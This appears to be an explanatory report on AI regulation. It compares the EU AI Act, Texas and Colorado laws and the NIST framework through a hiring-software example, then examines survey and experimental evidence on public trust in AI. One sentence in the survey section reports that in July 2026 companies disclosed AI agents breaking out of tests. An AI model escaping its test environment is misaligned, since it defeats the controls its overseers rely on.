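**Houston.** The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* places "very little" of the compliance burden on private employers, according to *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025). The employer does not have to tell applicants that it uses the software, because the act requires notice only from government agencies and health care providers, and its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. Houston cannot require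 that notice itself through a law like New York City's, because the act overrides local rules on the use of AI.

Federal discrimination law covers unintended discriminatory effects in both Denver and Houston. A woman rejected for a job can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and later sue, but only the employer and the supplier can see that the software chose 28 men and 12 women.

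### What both sides recommend

The supplier could use many of the same procedures for all three customers. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the NIST framework overlap on four main practices.

| Practice | AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Prepare a technical file before sale and keep it for ten years | Record the risk tolerance, the test results and the remaining risks |
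| Testing | Test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Test before release and regularly afterwards, including for bias |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Define and document how people will oversee the system |
| Monitoring | Collect evidence throughout the system's life and report serious incidents | Track the system in use and let people report problems |

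Some American organisations already have to do most of this. If a federal office in Houston used the software to hire staff, it would normally have to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI. These requirements have applied since April 2026, 20 months before the Berlin employer's duties begin. An applicant could therefore have more protection when applying for a federal job in Houston than for a private job in Berlin.

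Even the Texas act gives companies a reason to keep records. After receiving a complaint through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can ask a company for the software's performance measures and known limitations, and for a description of its training data and monitoring. A supplier that had never tested the software could provide little of this information. But the act describes the website as being for consumers, so it is unclear whether a job applicant's complaint would allow the attorney general to make such a request.

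### Differences in law

Suppose the supplier retrains the software and it now selects 12 per cent of men and 9 per cent of women. Under the AI Act, the supplier decides whether the remaining gap is acceptable, but an authority can overrule it. Under the NIST framework, the organisation's own decision is final. The Colorado and Texas acts do not require anyone to decide this, although a court could still find that the gap breaks discrimination law.

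The EU and the United States also forbid different things. If the supplier added a feature that infers enthusiasm from applicants' faces in video interviews, the EU would prohibit it regardless of testing, because its ban on recognising emotions at work extends to recruitment. Colorado's act would require disclosure if the result influenced the decision, and the Texas act would generally allow the feature unless someone intended to discriminate.

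Texas prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring by government bodies and systems that deliberately encourage suicide. Most of its prohibitions depend on what the developer or user intended. The EU's bans more often depend on what a system does or what it is for, so an authority can stop the emotion feature without proving a bad motive.

Whether a law applies before anyone is harmed matters most to job applicants who would never discover a flaw in the software. From December 2027, EU authorities can fine the supplier for selling untested software even if nobody has yet lost a job because of it. The Texas attorney general cannot seek a penalty under the state's AI act for a system that nobody has put into use. Colorado's act does not require anyone to find such a flaw before the software is used.

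### The attempt to align the two systems

The EU and the US tried to bring their approaches closer through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and senior officials set up in 2021. In December 2022 the council published the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, which acknowledged that the two sides might disagree on who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary action.

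The roadmap concentrated on technical work rather than those disagreements. It called for three groups of experts to work on shared terms, on standards and tools, and on tracking risks. Later, the two sides would build a public collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness and develop compatible tests. This could have saved the hiring software's supplier some work by letting it use one accepted bias test in both markets. But the roadmap stated that the collection would not limit what either side's regulators could do.

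Officials repeated this limit to companies and civil society groups. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that both sides would keep "full autonomy" and that the council would not produce standards. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the council an important forum but thought its non-binding nature limited its effect.

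The work on terminology produced the clearest result, a list of 65 terms that the experts published in May 2023 and revised in April 2024. Ministers were still promising compatible rules in January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Report on TTC's Trustworthy AI and Risk Management Roadmap*. They met again that April, but the council does not appear to have held a ministerial meeting since. The planned collection of measurement methods does not appear to have opened either.

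The Trump administration also moved away from the two documents that the roadmap gave as examples of the US approach. It dropped the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Biden White House published in 2022, and ordered changes to the NIST framework, which the roadmap had cited in draft form.

The EU and the United States still share some terms, partly because both were influenced by the definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Texas and the EU define an AI system in almost the same words, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The supplier can therefore expect its software to count as AI under both laws, but the shared definition does not give the Houston applicant any of the Berlin applicant's rights.

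### What can a mapping do for a company?

Companies that work under several sets of rules can use a crosswalk, a mapping that lists related parts of two documents side by side. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* collects mappings between its framework and other guidance, including several international standards. Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, the effects of AI on people and society, internal audits and improvement. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, which is not possible with ISO 31000 or the NIST framework.

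A mapping between frameworks can show the hiring software's supplier which of its existing records might be useful under another framework. For example, the NIST framework recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems. The mapping NIST hosts links this recommendation to guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff. A company with a good inventory would already have some of that information, but it might not have recorded where its training data came from.

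Another row links NIST's advice on retiring AI systems safely to the ISO standard's guidance on operating and monitoring them. These subjects are related, but a company can monitor its software well and have no plan for switching it off. The mapping used the final draft of the ISO standard, so a careful company would check the published text. NIST warns that listing a mapping does not mean either document fully covers the other.

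The AI Act mapping on NIST's list is even less suitable as a guide to compliance. It relates NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the Commission's proposal, and it dates from January 2023, before Parliament and the Council agreed on the final Act and later amended it through the AI Omnibus. The mapping can help explain the ideas the two texts share, but not what the supplier must do by December 2027.

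### Why an ISO certificate does not prove compliance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while the AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk system. A certified supplier could have clear responsibilities, regular audits and a documented process for assessing risk, and still sell software that undervalues part-time work. It would still need the technical file, the bias tests, the declaration of conformity and the entry in the EU database.

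The certificate also brings no presumption of compliance, because the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards can provide one. ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations considerable freedom to choose their objectives, the activities the certificate covers and the level of risk they accept, so a certificate might cover only one part of the supplier's business and leave out the hiring software.

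Certification may still help the supplier. Its procedures and training could help it meet the Act's quality management requirements, and employers may prefer a certified supplier. In Texas, ISO/IEC 42001 might count as a recognised framework under the state act's safe harbour. In Colorado, following the standard no longer supports a legal defence, as GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, notes.

### Do EU rules spread to other markets?

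The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". It can happen when companies apply EU rules worldwide because making separate products would cost more, or when other governments copy the rules.

The hiring software shows how far the first kind might go. If the supplier retrains its model to treat part-time work fairly, it has little reason to keep selling the flawed version in Houston. Applicants there would then benefit from the AI Act without having rights under it. But the supplier can easily switch off the emotion feature only in Berlin, and it has no commercial reason to give rejected applicants in Houston an explanation. EU rules are therefore more likely to spread through changes to the underlying model than through notices, explanations or bans on particular features. This is a prediction, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

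Evidence that other governments copy the AI Act is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and lending, much as the EU will, but it has no list of prohibited uses like the EU's. Organisations in South Korea, Japan and Singapore have helped map their national guidance to the NIST framework, so other countries also consult a US model.

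Colorado first moved towards the EU's approach and then away from it. Goodwin links this reversal partly to the EU's delay, which suggests that other governments may follow the EU when it pulls back as well as when it regulates.

### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration has tried to stop EU digital rules from burdening American companies, whether or not those rules spread. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised foreign governments for tightening rules on US technology companies. Later that month, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In April, American diplomats objected to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

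The dispute then became part of trade negotiations. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the US agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". A few days later, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

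In December 2025, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had told diplomats to oppose foreign laws restricting how American technology companies handle data.

Most of these threats concerned online platforms, competition, data or taxes more than the AI Act. Still, the timing made some critics suspect that American pressure had influenced the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. That pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the missing standards were reason enough to consider one.

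The EU's later decisions do not suggest that it gave in completely. It kept the fines and the original bans, added a ban on nudification apps, and in August 2026 began questioning American developers about their models.

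## Do these rules give the public reason to trust AI?

The rules give people some reason to trust particular AI systems, such as medical software that a regulator has examined, but not yet AI in general. Most people in both the EU and the US want AI regulated, but there is little evidence so far that the existing rules have made them more confident in it.

### What do officials and companies promise?

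The European Commission has long hoped that regulation would lead people to use AI more. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace this hope to a 2020 White Paper, in which the Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission proposed an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to adopt the technology. It now states on its website that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

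Article 1 of the EU AI Act aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act has no explicit goal for human trust, either between people or in institutions. The Act regulates AI systems and the companies behind them, and the European Commission expects public trust to follow.

According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), managing risks will help to "enhance trustworthiness, and in turn, cultivate public trust". The Office of Management and Budget put "public trust" in the title of its 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI.

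*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that when six companies signed the White House Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if the companies and the president did this right, "we can win safely". The Accord's commitments concern controls and audits, so any gain in public confidence would have to come from what the audits find and how much of that the public learns.

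### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. Laux and colleagues define it simply as the willingness to make yourself vulnerable to someone when you are unsure what they will do. Trustworthiness is a quality of whatever you trust. For an AI system, it depends on how well the system works and on how the people who build, sell and use it behave.

The philosophical paper *Keep Trusting* notes that nobody has settled exactly what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST lists seven characteristics, and an expert group that advised the Commission drew up a different list of seven in 2019. Some philosophers argue that software can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no intentions towards anyone. On their view, a patient who says she trusts her hospital's triage software actually trusts the hospital, the supplier and whoever supervises them.

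More trust in an AI system is good only where the system deserves it. Suppose two smartwatches use AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. One misses 5 per cent of cases and the other misses 30 per cent, while an ordinary check-up misses 15 per cent. Advertising then persuades 300 people with the condition to rely on a watch instead of a check-up.

| What the 300 people rely on | Cases missed |
|---|---|
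| A check-up | 45 |
| The better watch | 15 |
| The worse watch | 90 |

The campaign increases trust equally whichever watch it promotes, but promoting the better watch prevents 30 missed cases, while promoting the worse one causes 45 additional missed cases.

People can also have good reasons to distrust a system that officials consider sound. Laux and colleagues mention groups that have faced discrimination, which may reasonably want more than an official's assurance. Black patients in the United States, for example, might remember the software that underestimated their need for extra care.

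### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Laux and colleagues argue that the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, high-risk systems would undergo a conformity assessment to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". A system could pass only if its residual risk was judged acceptable, and in most cases the provider would make that judgment itself. A company's opinion that its own product is safe enough could therefore become an official reason for the public to trust it.

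Critics argue that deciding what risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and that the people who bear the risk may not share the views of the engineers who make that judgement. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks and accountability, so nobody can establish it permanently before a product goes on sale.

The first objection also applies to the final Act, because Article 9 still does not say who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it does not require providers to consult anyone. The exam-marking company could truthfully report that its 2.4 per cent error rate for pupils with dyslexia was within its own limit. A pupil would still want to know who chose the limit, whether examiners really check the doubtful grades, and whether an appeal gets a proper hearing.

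The second objection is too strong. The proposal already required providers to monitor their systems after sale, and the final Act added a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation of some decisions. Laux and colleagues ask for continuing checks of this kind, although people cannot yet use most of them against high-risk systems.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* takes a more favourable view, treating the CE mark as a proxy for trustworthiness. Most people cannot inspect a hiring tool, just as they cannot test a kettle's wiring, so they need a proxy, and human regulators supervise the process behind the CE mark. Relying on the mark is reasonable if faulty products rarely get it.

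Suppose that 80 of the 100 hiring tools on sale are sound and 20 are faulty. If providers assess their own tools generously, all the sound tools and 15 of the faulty ones might get the mark. Then 84 per cent of marked tools would be sound, hardly better than the 80 per cent among all tools on sale. If strict assessors passed 76 of the sound tools and only two of the faulty ones, 97 per cent of marked tools would be sound. An employer would have good reason to rely on the mark only in the second case, but could not tell from the mark itself how strict the assessment had been.

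The mark could even do harm if it made people less critical. Laux and colleagues cite a finding by Bigman and others that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. A rejected applicant who hears that the software is officially approved may be less inclined to ask why it rejected her.

Laux and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of trust in AI, though only in the public sector. They searched two databases in April 2022 and kept 71 papers, of which 33 were empirical. Only nine of these examined what affects citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI, and none had participants from the EU. The review therefore shows that the Commission had little evidence for its expectation, which may still be correct.

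### The steps from a rule to public confidence

The official argument depends on several steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The rule leads organisations to comply | Weak for New York City's hiring audits, mixed for US agencies, not yet available for the EU's high-risk rules |
| Compliance makes AI systems safer or fairer | Almost none |
| People can see proof of compliance | They can see some notices and database entries, but few test results |
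| Proof makes people trust the system more | Experiments with mixed results |
| Trust leads people to use AI more | Plausible, but use has also grown while trust stayed low |

The third step is a particular problem for the people high-risk systems affect. The CE mark is meant mainly for buyers. A job applicant in Berlin will learn from the employer that software helped to rank her, but she won't see the supplier's technical file and may never see the mark. In the public part of the EU database, she can find out that the supplier has registered the system, but not how often the software makes mistakes.

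For many uses on the EU's high-risk list, uptake depends little on public trust. Someone who distrusts chatbots can avoid them, but a pupil cannot choose how an exam is marked, and an applicant who distrusts ranking software may have to give up applying for the job. Uptake in these cases depends on whether exam boards and employers trust the software, so it could grow quickly even if pupils and applicants have no confidence in the software.

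### What do the surveys show?

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and 43 per cent considered existing laws and safeguards adequate. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI (57 per cent) than those in advanced ones (39 per cent). KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits from demand for safeguards, though the university led the research.

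In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. The median across countries was 53 per cent trusting the EU, 37 per cent the US and 27 per cent China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI and 47 per cent did not. The EU's high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so its lead probably reflects its general reputation more than any results.

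Eurobarometer, the EU's own polling series, shows strong support for regulation. The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of respondents wanted AI development carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrained developers. Another 15 per cent preferred development without restrictions, according to HTN, a health technology news site. Neither option clearly suits someone who wants light rules. Respondents' main barriers to using AI were privacy (39 per cent), inaccurate information (36 per cent), and ethical problems or misuse (32 per cent).

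Americans seem to be more worried about AI than Europeans. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI already harmed society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. The AI Act, which applies in neither the US nor Britain, may not explain this difference, because between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or did not know what to think of AI's merits. Pew's results do not fit that explanation well either, since about half of Italians, the same share as Americans, were more concerned than excited about AI.

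Four American polls from 2026 add detail. Quinnipiac University published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March and a second poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The most recent poll is *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

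| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 March | How often people can trust information from AI | 21% most or almost all of the time; 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats; 21% Republicans; 39% neither |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast; 8% too slow |
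| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% some or a lot; 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% in favour; 9% against |
| Navigator | Published 21 October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more; 12% less |

The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults by phone and had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

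The questions are about different things, so the figures cannot be combined into a single measure of trust. Someone may believe most of what a chatbot tells her and still distrust the company that made it. Support for more regulation is not a sign of trust either, because people often want rules when they distrust those in charge. In Navigator's poll, that support was six points higher than in December 2025 and included majorities of both parties.

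People may also be wrong about what would make them trust AI. In a survey of about 4,000 people in eight European countries, *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) found that respondents considered national laws among the most important measures for increasing trust. But the respondents also said they knew little about AI, and they had not yet lived under such a law.

None of these American polls can measure whether the White House Accord reassured anyone. AP-NORC finished its interviews the day before the signing, and Quinnipiac published its results the day after. Navigator's poll came out three weeks later, but it asked about regulation in general.

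### What else could explain these attitudes?

In July 2026, companies began to disclose that AI agents had broken out of tests. This news may have influenced public opinion, but it does not seem to explain the main change in Quinnipiac's polls, which came earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after the disclosures, the figure was 53 per cent. However, a question about daily life may not capture fears of a rogue agent.

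Familiarity with AI does not necessarily lead people to trust it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent, but Quinnipiac University Poll found that only about a fifth mostly trusted the information they got. Many people may find AI helpful but unreliable, and so check the answers that matter.

Using AI may make people more confident that they understand it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a non-random online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Among daily users of AI, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents. Yet when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right and the whole sample 48 per cent. If each question had only two possible answers, they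 could have done as well by guessing. Greater confidence among frequent users is therefore weak evidence that their trust is well placed.

Attitudes to government probably matter too. Rutgers found that overall confidence had barely moved since its earlier survey, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans had reversed, probably because the president had changed. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, though both groups lived under the same rules.

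*Beyond the machine*, a September 2026 study, proposes a theory that people who trust institutions and other people extend some of that trust to AI, and that fear, optimism, job worries and belief in their own abilities also affect how much they trust it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people in the United States who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation of AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to.

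Correlations like these do not show which attitude came first. Laux and colleagues describe two possibilities. People may accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, in which case they would have to trust the AI Act before it could create trust in AI. Or they may already like the technology, and therefore accept its risks and trust its regulator. Their experience of AI would then matter more than the law.

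Trust in regulators is also hard to measure. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, a 2026 study, measured it by asking whether people were comfortable giving the central government data about their use of AI. Someone could think a regulator highly competent and still refuse to share that data, and the study includes a caveat that it covers only one kind of trust.

### Do approval and labels change people's minds?

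Experiments can answer this question better than polls because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. The clearest support for official checks comes from medicine. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients to imagine that a doctor had recommended an AI smartwatch app for detecting an irregular heartbeat. The patients saw labels that varied in eight ways, including whether they mentioned regulatory approval.

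In one experiment, patients chose between 16 pairs of labels. Four kinds of information each raised the likelihood of trusting the device by 14 to 19 per cent: regulatory approval, high accuracy, oversight by a health care provider, and the benefit over usual care. In a second experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time. Mentioning approval raised the odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the device by 73 per cent and lowered the odds of greater doubt by 39 per cent.

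An odds ratio of 1.73 is a moderate effect. If 40 per cent of patients not given the information would say they were likely to use the device, about 54 per cent of patients given the information would say so.

The experiment was limited because its participants were volunteers and the device was hypothetical, so nobody had to wear it. It compared labels that mentioned approval with labels that did not, so it cannot show how patients would react to a device that a regulator had rejected.

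Information about how the company would find and handle malfunctions influenced patients less than approval did, which is awkward for supporters of risk management. Patients seem to have cared more about having an authority vouch for the device than about knowing how its maker managed risk. That is sensible if the authority has examined the device closely, but patients may not know that the FDA often clears AI devices without a clinical trial.

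Results outside medicine are less consistent. In a 2023 Swiss study, Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about AI with and without a certification label. The label increased their trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. Because the same people judged both versions, they may have guessed which answer was expected.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, reviews mixed evidence on whether labels increase trust. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in one 2016 study, but a 2008 study found no effect of labels, possibly because participants did not know what the labels meant, and a 2024 study found no effect of AI certification. One explanation is that labels increase trust among people who doubt a system but have no further effect once people think it is good enough. Stated trust and behaviour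 can also differ. The full title of the robo-advisor study suggests that mathematical proof that software works correctly may matter little for how much people say they trust it, yet still affect how they invest.

Calling AI "trustworthy" can change how people see it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars as either trustworthy or reliable. The choice of word did not significantly change their judgements of three scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the AI would be easier to use and more benevolent. If the EU's use of the word also leads people to see good intentions in software, which has none, it could encourage unwarranted trust.

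Who issues a label also matters. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, many participants liked the idea of a central issuing body, but some were sceptical of regulation itself. One distinguished trust in AI generally from trust in a label's information about a model's performance.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that users' confidence in labels on AI-generated images was fragile once mistakes occurred. The EU's new duty to mark synthetic content carries this risk, because a few convincing fakes without a mark, or real photographs with one, could make people ignore the system. Greater openness can also reduce trust. Laux and colleagues cite the annual reports on animal experiments that the British government had to make to Parliament. These were meant to reassure the public but seem to have increased mistrust of scientists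 and drug companies, though disclosing the information may still have been right.

Acceptance also depends on the task. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) therefore asked 923 Swiss participants about a list of tasks instead of AI in general. In an earlier Japanese experiment by Naomi Aoki, people trusted government chatbots less for parenting advice than for questions about sorting waste. The AI Act does not list either use as high-risk.

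Some of the best evidence on what makes people trust AI concerns human oversight. In another experiment, Aoki told people in Japan that AI would help prepare a care plan for someone who needed nursing care. They were more likely to trust this plan over one made without AI if they were also told that a person remained involved in the decision. Explaining why the government used AI made no clear difference.

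But people can usually tell only that a human is involved, not what that human does. Laux and colleagues warn that an assurance of human involvement may raise trust even when the person has little influence on the result. If the exam board promises that examiners check every doubtful grade, parents may feel reassured even if the examiners spend only ten seconds on each script. Colorado's new rules address this problem in hiring, because an employer that credits a person with the decision needs evidence that the person's review was genuine.
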